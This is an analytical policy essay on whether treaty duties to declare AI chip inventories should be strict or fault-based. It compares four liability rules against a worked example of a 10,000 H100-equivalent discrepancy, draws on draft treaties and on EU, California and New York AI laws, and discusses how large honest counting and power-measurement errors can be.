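# Strict or fault-based duties of accuracy in declarations of AI compute

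## What a compute declaration promises and four ways to judge an error in it

A compute declaration is a state's formal report of the AI chips and data centers under its jurisdiction. AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI systems run on, such as Nvidia's H100. A data center is a facility that houses such chips, often many thousands of them, with their power supply, cooling and network. If governments ever agree to limit the scale of AI development, each will want to know how much computing capacity the others have, and an obvious first step is for every state to report its own. Some of those reports will not match what inspectors find. The agreement therefore needs a rule on whether an unexplained mismatch is itself a breach, or whether the accuser must first prove that the state meant to mislead or was careless.

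No international regime of compute declarations is in force. The latest understanding between the United States and China, described in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), covers military decisions, and neither government has explained how it will work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty but concedes that the political will for it does not exist. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more hopeful about the technical side and concludes that rules on data-center AI could be verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. In November,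 *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still called for more research and testing before the two countries could find arrangements acceptable to both. Compute declarations therefore have no track record, and the evidence has to come from drafts, models and neighboring fields.

### What a state reports and how others check it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares chips with other things an agreement could in principle count. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no physical space, so a state can easily hide them. Electricity is harder to hide but has many other uses. AI chips are both specialized and bulky, so inspectors can track them without prying into much else, and frontier AI development uses thousands of them for months. Their supply is also concentrated. According to the United Nations' *Verification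 of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

Baker and colleagues would have organizations declare both what large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. Declarations of use are more sensitive, because they would contain trained models, data and code. Declarations of ownership are closer to an inventory, which is all a verifier needs from the state to check a simple limit on computing capacity. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require this inventory to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above a small size. Since chips differ in speed, totals are given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, so two chips that are each half as fast count as one.

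Inspectors have to establish that such an inventory is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing. This distinction comes from nuclear inspection. Under its full-scope agreements with states, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has "both the right and the obligation" to verify correctness and completeness (IAEA 2013). Its system originally gave assurance about the correctness of declarations of nuclear material, but the agency lacked a firm basis for addressing completeness until a reform program that ended in a new model protocol in May 1997.

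Correctness is easier to verify than completeness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method that could start at once if states let inspectors in. Inspectors would visit the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that the chips stay there. Counting chips at declared sites won't reveal undeclared sites, though. To check completeness, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centers, partly because covert sites may be hard to detect and partly because they expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence can provide further evidence. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centers down to about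 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### The missing 10,000

Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. The verifying body, the international office or other party that checks declarations, adds up the supply records (factory shipments, export papers, sales) and gets 1,010,000. The discrepancy, the difference between what the state declared and what the verifying body observes or estimates, is 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one percent of the declared total.

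A one percent error is serious when it amounts to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the size above which their draft bans training. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours.

There are at least four ways to lose them.

The chips may be in transit on the reporting date. The manufacturer has recorded them as delivered to the state, but they are still in a customs warehouse, and the data center that ordered them has not yet added them to its inventory.

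Or someone made a unit conversion error. Chip makers often advertise a speed that is doubled by assuming the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation. An official converting other chips to H100-equivalents might divide their ordinary speed by the H100's doubled speed. If those chips are worth 20,000 H100-equivalents, the declaration is 10,000 short, even though every chip is in its place and every serial number is on the list.

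An error could also come from a careless contractor. The firm that keeps a large data center's inventory might copy last quarter's list and miss a hall that has since filled with new chips, though any inspector could walk in and count them.

Finally, the state may have put the chips in a hidden cluster, in a building that appears on no list, to train a system that the agreement forbids. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is about the smallest that intelligence services could probably find, and the state could split it among ten buildings.

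The conversion error makes the declaration incorrect. The contractor's lapse and the hidden cluster both make it incomplete, so an incomplete declaration does not prove bad faith. The chips in transit may leave it both correct and complete, if the agreement lets states wait until chips arrive to report them. From outside, all four causes look at first like the same shortfall of 10,000. The figure of 1,010,000 is also somewhat uncertain. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the American agency that enforces export controls as short of money and working with outdated technology, and some of the supply records would have to come from agencies like it.

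### Four rules

An agreement can treat a wrong declaration in at least four ways. All of them assume an error margin, which is the largest discrepancy the agreement tolerates without further action.

1. Absolute rule: any discrepancy beyond the error margin is a breach, whatever its cause.
2. Unexplained-discrepancy rule: a discrepancy beyond the error margin is a breach unless the state explains it in time.
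3. Negligence rule: a wrong declaration is a breach only if the state failed to take reasonable care.
4. Intent rule: a wrong declaration is a breach only if someone shows that the state meant to mislead.

The absolute rule and the unexplained-discrepancy rule impose a strict duty, since nobody has to prove fault. The negligence and intent rules impose a fault-based duty. General international law leaves the choice to each treaty. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a standard statement of the law of state responsibility, sets no general requirement of fault. The Commission holds that only the state's act matters unless the obligation itself requires a particular state of mind. Drafters who want a fault-based duty should therefore write it into the treaty.

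In this example, the error margin is half a percent, or 5,000 H100-equivalents, so the missing 10,000 fall outside it. A state has sixty days to explain a discrepancy. The four rules then apply to the four causes as follows.

| Cause | Absolute rule | Unexplained-discrepancy rule | Negligence rule | Intent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in transit | Breach | No breach if the shipping papers arrive in time | No breach if the state tracked its shipments with reasonable care | No breach |
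| Unit conversion error | Breach | No breach if the state shows the corrected sum in time | Breach if an ordinary check would have caught it | No breach |
| Careless contractor | Breach | No breach if the state shows the chips in time | Breach if the state supervised badly, or if the contractor's lapse counts as its own | No breach |
| Hidden cluster | Breach | Breach, unless a false explanation succeeds | Breach, if the accuser can show a lack of care | Breach, if the accuser can prove the intent |

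A debate limited to strict liability and proof of intent covers only the outer columns. Under the absolute rule, the verifying body never has to find out what caused a discrepancy, so the rule is quick to apply and hard to evade once the discrepancy is known. Its drawback is that it also treats false alarms as breaches. False alarms are discrepancies beyond the error margin in the declarations of states that are hiding nothing, and transit, conversion and the contractor all produce them. The intent rule spares all these states, but it may well spare the state with the hidden cluster too, because most of the evidence of its officials' intent is in that state's own files.

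The two middle rules each excuse some causes of error, but not the same ones. In the contractor case, a state that finds the forgotten hall within sixty days and opens it to inspectors has explained the discrepancy, even if its bookkeeping was sloppy. Under the negligence rule, the sloppy bookkeeping is itself the breach. If chips were in transit and their shipping papers burned with the warehouse office, the state has not been careless, so it complies with the negligence rule. But it breaches the unexplained-discrepancy rule because it cannot document where the chips were. The four rules therefore cannot be ranked simply from harsh to mild. An honest state with poor records and quick investigators should prefer the unexplained-discrepancy rule, while one with good procedures but bad luck with its paperwork should prefer the negligence rule.

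The difference also matters for a state that cheats. If caught with a hidden cluster, it could let inspectors into the building and blame a contractor. Under the unexplained-discrepancy rule, the state escapes liability if the verifying body accepts that story. The site is no longer secret, but in sixty days 10,000 H100-equivalents could already have performed about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, some fifty times the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under the negligence rule, a state that told the same story would come close to admitting negligence. An unexplained-discrepancy rule therefore needs to define a good explanation, and producing the missing chips probably should not be enough. Inspectors would also want to know what the chips had been running and for how long.

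### Four decisions

The choice of rule mostly determines what counts as a breach. Three other decisions are partly independent of that choice: who must prove the breach, how much error the agreement allows, and what penalty follows. Arguments about strictness often confuse these four decisions. For example, someone may object to a strict duty because the penalty would be too harsh.

A wrong declaration breaches the duty to declare accurately, but it does not necessarily mean that the state has also broken the limit the declaration serves, such as a ban on large training runs. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction for a state that refuses to cooperate with inspectors. An agreement can define the refusal as a procedural violation, and the other parties can also presume from it that the state is hiding a substantive one. An agreement could treat the missing 10,000 in either way, but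 presuming a substantive violation is much more serious.

Under any of the four rules, the verifying body has to prove that a discrepancy exists. Under the unexplained-discrepancy rule, the burden then passes to the declaring state, which has to account for the chips. A negligence rule can put the burden on either side. If the state must prove that it took care, the rule is much closer to a strict duty, because a state with no evidence of its diligence loses. Drafters can also shift the burden on intent to the state by presuming intent when the discrepancy exceeds a certain size. They also have to decide how sure the verifying body must be. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as a level that a verifier might accept when it concludes that a state complies. An agreement need not use the same figure for a finding of breach, and a state facing sanctions would surely want a higher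 one.

The error margin applies before any question of fault. If the agreement had tolerated a two percent error, the missing 10,000 H100-equivalents would have triggered no action under any of the four rules, whether or not they were in a hidden cluster. With a margin of half a percent, a state can still hide up to 5,000 without consequence if the rest of its declaration is exact. A narrower margin lets a state hide less but produces more false alarms, and how wide it has to be depends on the size of honest errors.

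Penalties can start very low. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose these responses, in rising order: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive inspection, a temporary shutdown of some or all of the state's clusters, and partial penalties, which would deter a state from building up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones. An agreement could attach the milder responses to a proven breach as well. A breach also need not be "material". Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a material breach means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose, and only a material breach entitles the other parties to suspend or end the treaty.

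An absolute rule whose only sanction is a recount at the state's expense may worry an honest government less than a negligence rule backed by trade sanctions. Under any of the four rules, an agreement could also reduce or waive the penalty for a self-correction, in which a state reports an error in its earlier declaration before anyone else finds it.

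## What AI treaty drafts and AI laws say about inaccurate reports

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each state 120 days to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. After that, the state must give the verifying body "an updated and accurate register" at least every 90 days. The draft doesn't define "accurate" or set an error margin, and it has no clause on whether a state that miscounts by accident has breached the treaty.

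Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses and leave many details to annexes they have not written, so those annexes could still include an error margin. As the draft stands, the register clause is closest to the absolute rule, since general international law doesn't add a fault requirement where a treaty has none. Several other clauses do include wording on fault, which makes it harder to argue that the drafters took a fault requirement for granted here.

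| Duty in the draft | Wording on fault | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility | None | Absolute |
| Submit an accurate register every 90 days | None | Absolute |
| Monitor the sale of loose chips, so that nobody can build an unmonitored cluster from them | "Reasonable efforts" | Negligence |
| Do not split up, hide or reassign chips to get around the register | "To evade" | Intent |
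| Do not hide violations from other states' satellites and sensors | "Deliberate concealment" | Intent |
| Report and halt a training run above the thresholds | Applies once the state "discovers" the run | Absolute, after discovery |

A state can meet one of these duties and still breach two others. Suppose a private buyer collects forty H100s one at a time and networks them in a garage. The state monitors chip sales well but misses this buyer. It has done its duty on sales because it made reasonable efforts, but it has failed to keep every cluster in a declared facility, and its register is incomplete. Scher and colleagues discuss private citizens who build a cluster from loose chips, and present the reasonable-efforts clause as the remedy. This suggests they would not want to blame the state, but it is in breach under the wording of the other two clauses.

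The draft would also mostly eliminate the unit conversion error in the example of the missing 10,000 H100-equivalents. It asks for a list of chips rather than a total, so the verifying body would do the conversion itself. The draft's formula also excludes the doubled speeds that chip makers advertise. An operator would need to do a conversion only to check whether a small cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents.

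Chips in transit should also cause fewer problems, because states must announce each transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. But the draft defines a cluster as any set of AI chips above the size limit, even if they are not plugged in. On a literal reading, a state would therefore have to declare a customs warehouse that held a few crates of H100s.

Broken chips count as working until the verifying body has arranged for someone to certify their destruction, so a state can't explain a shortfall by claiming that it scrapped the chips. The rule also catches honest operators. If one percent of a million chips failed and their owners threw them away, there would be a shortfall of 10,000 even though nobody had hidden any.

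The draft offers little to a state that finds its own mistake. A state that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and can resume only with the verifying body's approval. The draft does not promise a lower penalty in return. It also sets no specific duty to report errors in a register, so a state that notices one ten days after filing could apparently say nothing until the next update, eighty days later. Scher and colleagues would have each state set up a secure channel for researchers who accidentally discover a banned AI method. A similar channel for inventory errors would be easy to add.

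### From a discrepancy to the use of force

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any state can raise a concern about another, including about an ambiguous situation. The other state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter deadline because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may prove too long.

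This procedure resembles the unexplained-discrepancy rule, but the draft doesn't provide that a good explanation undoes the breach. A state that finds a forgotten hall of chips on the third day would have answered the concern, but its last register would still have been inaccurate, and someone would have to decide whether to hold that against it. Five days is also long enough for a determined state to cheat, since 10,000 H100s could perform about four times as many operations in that time as the draft allows for a single training run.

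If the clarification doesn't settle the matter, the matter goes to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The Council can call a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host state must grant access within 24 hours. The Council can also find a violation and respond with extra monitoring, confiscation of hardware or a call for sanctions. But it decides by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own soil and, it seems, a finding that it broke the treaty. A strict duty of accuracy might therefore have little effect on these two states, which matter most, within the treaty's procedure.

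A treaty can have this design without the veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has almost the same register clause and deadlines, but a council of fifteen members decides by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no veto, so the same missing chips could lead to a finding against any of them.

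Scher and colleagues also let a state take "protective actions" without going through the Council first if there is "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. They must be necessary and proportionate, and milder measures such as sanctions should come first unless time is short. The acting state must publish its reasons, and the Council reviews the action, but the review can come afterward. The acting state therefore decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, a term the draft doesn't define. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, such as a switch that disables chips remotely, and suggest requiring several parties to approve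 any enforcement action.

An inaccurate register breaches the treaty whatever the state intended, but the word "aimed" in this test means that protective action requires a forbidden purpose, as under the intent rule. The draft makes that purpose much easier to establish, because unauthorized AI development that exceeds the treaty's training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The developer has no way to rebut this assumption under the draft.

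The assumption covers AI development, so an inaccurate register alone does not trigger it. If 10,000 H100-equivalents are missing from the register, an accuser still needs evidence that somebody used them for an illegal training run, or separate evidence of the aim. This is probably the draft's most important protection for a state that has made an honest mistake, but it is incomplete. Undeclared chips found networked and running would make many governments suspect such a run, and "credible" is a low standard.

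The assumption may also apply to fairly small projects. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach the lower figure in 7.3 days. If the approval requirement is one of the "limits", a company that trains a model on them for eight days without permission is assumed under the treaty to be trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that models of this size have so far appeared harmless.

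They ignore developers' actual aims because, in their view, nobody knows how much further progress would produce a superintelligence, and the treaty must also prevent an accidental one. But when a government discovers an illegal run at one of its companies and reports it, as the draft requires, it gives other states the facts from which they may assume the forbidden aim. The draft doesn't exempt such a run from protective action, though an attack could hardly be necessary once the state has halted it.

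### Responses to doubtful findings

Baker and colleagues address a different problem, which is how to respond to ambiguous findings. Their five responses range from a request for clarification to partial penalties, and none depends on anyone's state of mind.

Baker and colleagues point to the standing commissions of experts that some arms control agreements have used to clarify doubtful findings. They quote a 1985 study that recommends such commissions for dealing promptly with "ambiguities, misunderstandings or technical violations". If discussion does not resolve the doubt, the verifier can concentrate on the suspicious site, with more frequent random checks, more analysts or more satellite time. The IAEA often responds to doubtful findings by having a nuclear facility's whole inventory taken again, which requires a lot of time and money. Baker and colleagues see this burden as an advantage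 because it gives the inspected side a reason to be careful in the first place. The repeat inventory is in effect a small strict penalty, since a state bears the burden whether it was careless or unlucky, and nobody has to accuse it of a breach.

More intrusive inspection can do a state much more harm. To protect secrets, an automated compliance test would normally reveal only a yes or a no. A verifier with doubts could ask for more output, but even a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm. It could also ask for people to examine the code and data directly, starting with the inspected side's own employees and ending with the verifier's. A government with military work in its data centers may fear such an inspection more than a fine. A treaty that required one for every unexplained discrepancy would be quite severe, even if it never used the word "breach".

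A temporary shutdown, which Baker and colleagues reserve for extreme cases, would rule out an ongoing violation on declared clusters, at a high economic cost, but it would not affect undeclared ones. If the missing 10,000 were in a hidden building, they would keep running while the state's declared clusters sat idle. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a standing version of this measure, which requires operators to power off any hardware whose use the verifying body cannot check well enough, again without anyone having to find a breach first.

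The last response, partial penalties, is the hardest to reconcile with any requirement of fault. Baker and colleagues would have the enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, while a violation remains unproven. This is meant to deter a state from splitting a large violation into small, doubtful ones.

Suppose the verifying body finds five discrepancies over several years and thinks each has a 30 percent chance of being deliberate. If it must prove intent in each case, it will punish none of them, although the chance that at least one was deliberate is 83 percent if the cases are independent. If each discrepancy instead brought 30 percent of the full penalty, the state's penalties would add up to one and a half full penalties.

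An honest state with five false alarms would receive the same penalty. The cases are also unlikely to be independent, since a government that has cheated once is more likely to cheat again, and one with bad bookkeeping will keep making the same mistake. Baker and colleagues do not say how large the partial penalty should be or how the verifier should arrive at its probabilities. Estimates of computing from a data center's power use, for instance, have their own errors. Without a good idea of how often honest states trigger an alarm, the 30 percent in this example would be little more than a guess.

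These responses do not exactly match any of the four rules. They are closest to the unexplained-discrepancy rule, because most of the pressure ends once the state has cleared up the doubt. However, their strength depends on how much suspicion remains, whereas under that rule a state is either in breach or not.

Better measurement would produce fewer doubtful findings. Shih and colleagues examine how two governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that the other side can check, through oversight, technical proofs or the infrastructure itself. A claim that one hall contains 8,000 chips of a certain type leaves less room for honest error than a claim about national capacity. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the United States and China could research verification methods in a way that both trust. If the two countries tested their instruments together, they could learn how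 often the instruments raise false alarms before anyone's reputation depended on the results.

### Fault in three AI laws

Laws in Europe, California and New York now apply some form of negligence standard to wrong statements by AI companies.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the company "intentionally or negligently" broke the rules or supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" (European Commission, *Article 101*, reflecting the Act as of July 27, 2026). Nuclear inspectors also check whether states' declarations are incorrect or incomplete.

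These fault words are a condition for the fine, not part of the duty itself. A company could presumably break a rule without negligence, and it would then be in breach but owe no fine under this article. Treaty drafters could copy this arrangement. Any register that is wrong beyond the error margin would be a breach, which the state would have to correct, but only a careless or dishonest state would face a penalty. An honest government might find a strict duty easier to accept on these terms. The verifying body could demand a correction at once, before anyone decides whether the state was at fault.

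The procedure also favors the accused company. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before it decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The EU AI Act treats false reports as more serious in some places than in others. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for wrong information is the same as for breaking the substantive rules. Elsewhere in the Act it is much lower. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, puts the maximum for giving national authorities wrong information at €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, compared with €35 million or 7 percent for a prohibited use of AI. A treaty could use either approach, but equal maximums make more sense if a false declaration is the main way to hide something dangerous, such as an undeclared cluster. The EU also allows a margin of error in companies' estimates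 of training compute, so liability for an inaccurate estimate does not depend on fault alone.

According to the text on Counsel Stack, California's law SB 53 bars frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. Large developers must also send a state office summaries of the risks they have assessed from using their models internally, by default every three months, about as often as states would update the chip register. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers later narrowed the ban on false statements to exempt those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

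Both conditions must hold, so a company that sincerely believes a false statement is still liable if the belief was unreasonable. SB 53 therefore follows the negligence rule. Because lawmakers wrote this as an exception, a court may well expect the company to show that it qualifies. The word "materially" excludes trivial mistakes, a bit like an error margin, but it has no number attached. For chip counts, a numerical margin would be possible and better.

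The penalties are small by European standards. Under the penalty section, also on Counsel Stack, the fine for a violation is at most $1 million, depending on severity. That section covers only large developers. It sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was more lenient at first. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in the documents that the law required, according to the National Law Review. A company that was only careless did not violate this rule, so it was close to the intent rule. Hochul signed an amended act on March 27, 2026, which replaced that version. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the amended act has the same exception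 as California's for good-faith, reasonable statements, at least where large developers describe how they follow their own safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the duties of all frontier developers, large or not. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

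California reached this standard by adding the exception to a stricter ban, while New York tightened a ban that had covered only knowing falsehoods. The two states did not decide independently, so their agreement does not show that negligence is the natural compromise. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul signed the original law only on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and that the result closely follows California's. California's exception was itself part of a general softening of the bill, which also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of this is evidence that a negligence standard produces more accurate reports. Tax, customs and export control law are better places to look for such evidence, because they have penalized wrong reports for much longer.

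### From companies to states

The American laws mostly concern statements about risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, among other things, a "foreseeable and material risk", in the text published as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Careful experts can disagree about whether a model poses such a risk, so a strict duty would punish companies for forecasts that turned out wrong. This reason for requiring fault mostly doesn't apply to compute declarations, because the number of chips in a building is a matter of fact. The European rule on incorrect or incomplete information is a closer comparison, and even there the Commission must find at least negligence before it can impose a fine.

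Fault is also easier to prove against a company than against a state. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and access to the model, and it can fine a company that negligently or deliberately fails to comply. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), on California's experience in the year after SB 53 passed, describes a similar arrangement. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to manage and disclose their risks, while government bodies get the power to check what they claim. An international verifying body would have no such power over a defense ministry unless the ministry's government had agreed to it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could veto the inspection that might produce the evidence. A negligence standard that works in EU or California law could therefore fail between states because no one could obtain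 the files.

Drafters can also learn little from domestic law about which rule states would accept, because a legislature can bind a company against its will, but a state has to agree to a treaty. Under the draft, a state that joined could withdraw with twelve months' notice, though it would have to give up its clusters.

Another difference is that a government's declaration will consist largely of what companies have told it. A treaty could hold the state to a strict duty while the state holds its companies to a fault-based one. Governments have long had to turn treaty duties into duties for companies. The United States did so for the Chemical Weapons Convention with a 1998 act and Commerce Department regulations, as Scher and colleagues recount. But different rules leave a gap. If an operator took reasonable care and still overlooked a hall of chips, its government would be in breach of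 the draft treaty's register clause, even though the operator would not be liable under a law like California's. The government could close the gap with stricter domestic rules or with its own audits before each register is due. It could also explain to the other states that the operator acted in good faith, but the draft gives them no guidance on whether to accept that explanation.

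## How large honest errors are and how an error margin works

An operator that takes reasonable care could still overlook a whole hall of chips, but most honest errors are probably smaller, and an agreement can allow for them with an error margin. How wide the margin has to be depends on what the verifying body measures. Inspectors can count chips almost exactly. Estimates of how much the chips have computed can be wrong by a third or more, and so can analysts' estimates of a country's chip stock from company accounts.

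### Counting chips

Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so counting them should be more exact than weighing a powder or reading a meter. Besides counting the chips at a site, inspectors could physically check the serial numbers of a random sample, as IAPS proposes. The sample can be fairly small. If 250 of the 25,000 chips on a site's list are missing, inspectors who look for 300 of them at random have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 25 are missing, they have to look for about 2,800 to have the same chance. This tests whether the list is correct. To test whether it is complete for that site, inspectors would pick chips at random from the racks and look for them on the list.

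There seem to be no published figures on how often data-center inventories are wrong. More is known about the records a verifying body would check them against. These records can differ from the true stock for several innocent reasons.

Timing is one source of honest error. If a state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents adds 50 percent a year, about 10,000 arrive every week. If a seller's records ran one week ahead of the state's register, that would account for the whole shortfall of 10,000 in the earlier example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks the AI industry, tries to count chips once they are delivered, and notes that installing them takes additional time. Some companies' financial quarters also don't match the calendar, so Epoch spreads their sales evenly over time to make them fit. A mismatch of one month would amount to about 40,000 H100-equivalents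 in this example. Factory output also differs from sales. For its estimates of chip components, Epoch AI's *Methodology* adjusts for manufacturing lags, growing inventories and stock stranded by export controls. An agreement could avoid much of this confusion by setting one reporting date and one event, such as arrival at the data center, that puts a chip on the register.

Repairs and retirements cause errors too. A chip away for repair is on the list but not in its rack, and its replacement may have a different serial number. Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips from its totals, since it thinks they make little difference while sales grow so quickly. They would matter more for a register that has to be accurate to a few hundred chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to certify their destruction. This would give owners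 a reason to hand them in.

American export records are a poor substitute for an inventory because, according to IAPS, they show how many chips exporters have shipped over the years but not how many are at a site now. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs either, though data centers with a special American approval must keep them and report twice a year. An agreement would therefore need a new count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects a census of existing chips, which would draw on chip makers' records and perhaps on government registries. A registry could then track each chip from fabrication to destruction, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to the way inspectors account for nuclear material.

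Converting chips to H100-equivalents can go wrong in other ways besides doubled speeds. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in a common 8-bit number format, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures mentions that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated 10 percent faster in the company's GB200 systems than as standalone products. It also recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so an official who took his figure of six million chips literally would overstate the three million shipped by a factor of two.

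Experts can also disagree about the unit itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has purchased about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. These come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

### Inferring use from power

Some agreements would also restrict what states do with their chips. Baker and colleagues describe "compute accounting" for these agreements in an appendix. The verifying body estimates how much computing a site has done and checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Scher and Thiergart say the aim is to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

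Compute is hard to calculate from electricity use. The verifying body would have to multiply a chip's power draw at each moment by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy, then add up the results. According to Baker and colleagues, the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the type of operation, traffic to and from memory, clock speed, cooling and even wear. A chip's utilization, the share of its theoretical peak speed that it achieves, can be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 90 percent. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

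Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy per operation varied about twofold within a single number format and about 25-fold across formats. They allowed only 5 percent either way for meter error, so a better meter would not help much.

There is also more than one way to count operations. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model operations, which leave out these repeats, from hardware operations, which include them. The verifying body can check the declared model operations by rerunning parts of the work, but it then has to connect them to what the chips physically did. Baker and colleagues consider three ways to do this:

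1. Count the hours that chips were active, and calculate how many of those hours the declared work would take on efficiently run chips.
2. Estimate the hardware operations from measurements, and assume a low ratio of hardware operations to model operations.
3. Check whether the chips' power draw over time, or another physical pattern, looks as the declared work should.

The first two deliberately use assumptions that leave little room for hidden work, and honest operators may fall short of them. If the verifying body assumes 50 percent utilization and an honest operator manages only 35 percent, the declared work accounts for 70 percent of the chip-hours, and at a site with 25,000 chips, 7,500 would seem to have been doing something else. If the verifying body assumes no repeated operations and an honest training run repeated a quarter of them, a fifth of the hardware operations would be unexplained.

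Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying body could assume a utilization that is achievable in practice and help operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. They also suggest that, under the second method, it could forbid operators from exceeding the assumed ratio, although a complete ban on repeated operations would make training much less efficient. Some operators also have good reasons for low throughput, such as running a service that has to respond quickly.

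The assumptions are cautious, so these errors mostly make honest operators look suspicious. They therefore do not cancel out across many sites. A strict duty that relied on the first method would punish states for inefficient software.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a version of the third method on one Nvidia H200. A monitor learned what the chip's electric current looks like during declared work, including idle time, and raised an alarm when the current differed. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm on one chip is a very weak basis for estimating a rate.

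Inspectors can make honest mistakes too. Kimpson gives the example of inspectors who forget to record some of the work an operator has declared. When the monitor had no recordings of idle time, it signalled an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. If an absolute rule relied on this monitor, the state would be in breach because of the inspectors' mistake.

### Estimating a country's stock from outside

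Without access to data centers, analysts have to work from company revenues, chip prices and news reports. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's database have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. A central estimate of 1 million chips would then have a range of about 700,000 to 1.4 million, with a one in ten chance that the true number lies outside it. For China, ChinaTalk estimates legal purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000, and neither this range nor Epoch AI's is narrow enough to settle a dispute over one percent.

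Nvidia's own figures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia said that, outside China, it had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15 percent too low, but the combined total was only about 2 percent off. Epoch suspects that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, which would explain why the two errors partly cancel out. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records another innocent error, a bug that made the code use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025 and so lowered the estimated number of Nvidia chips.

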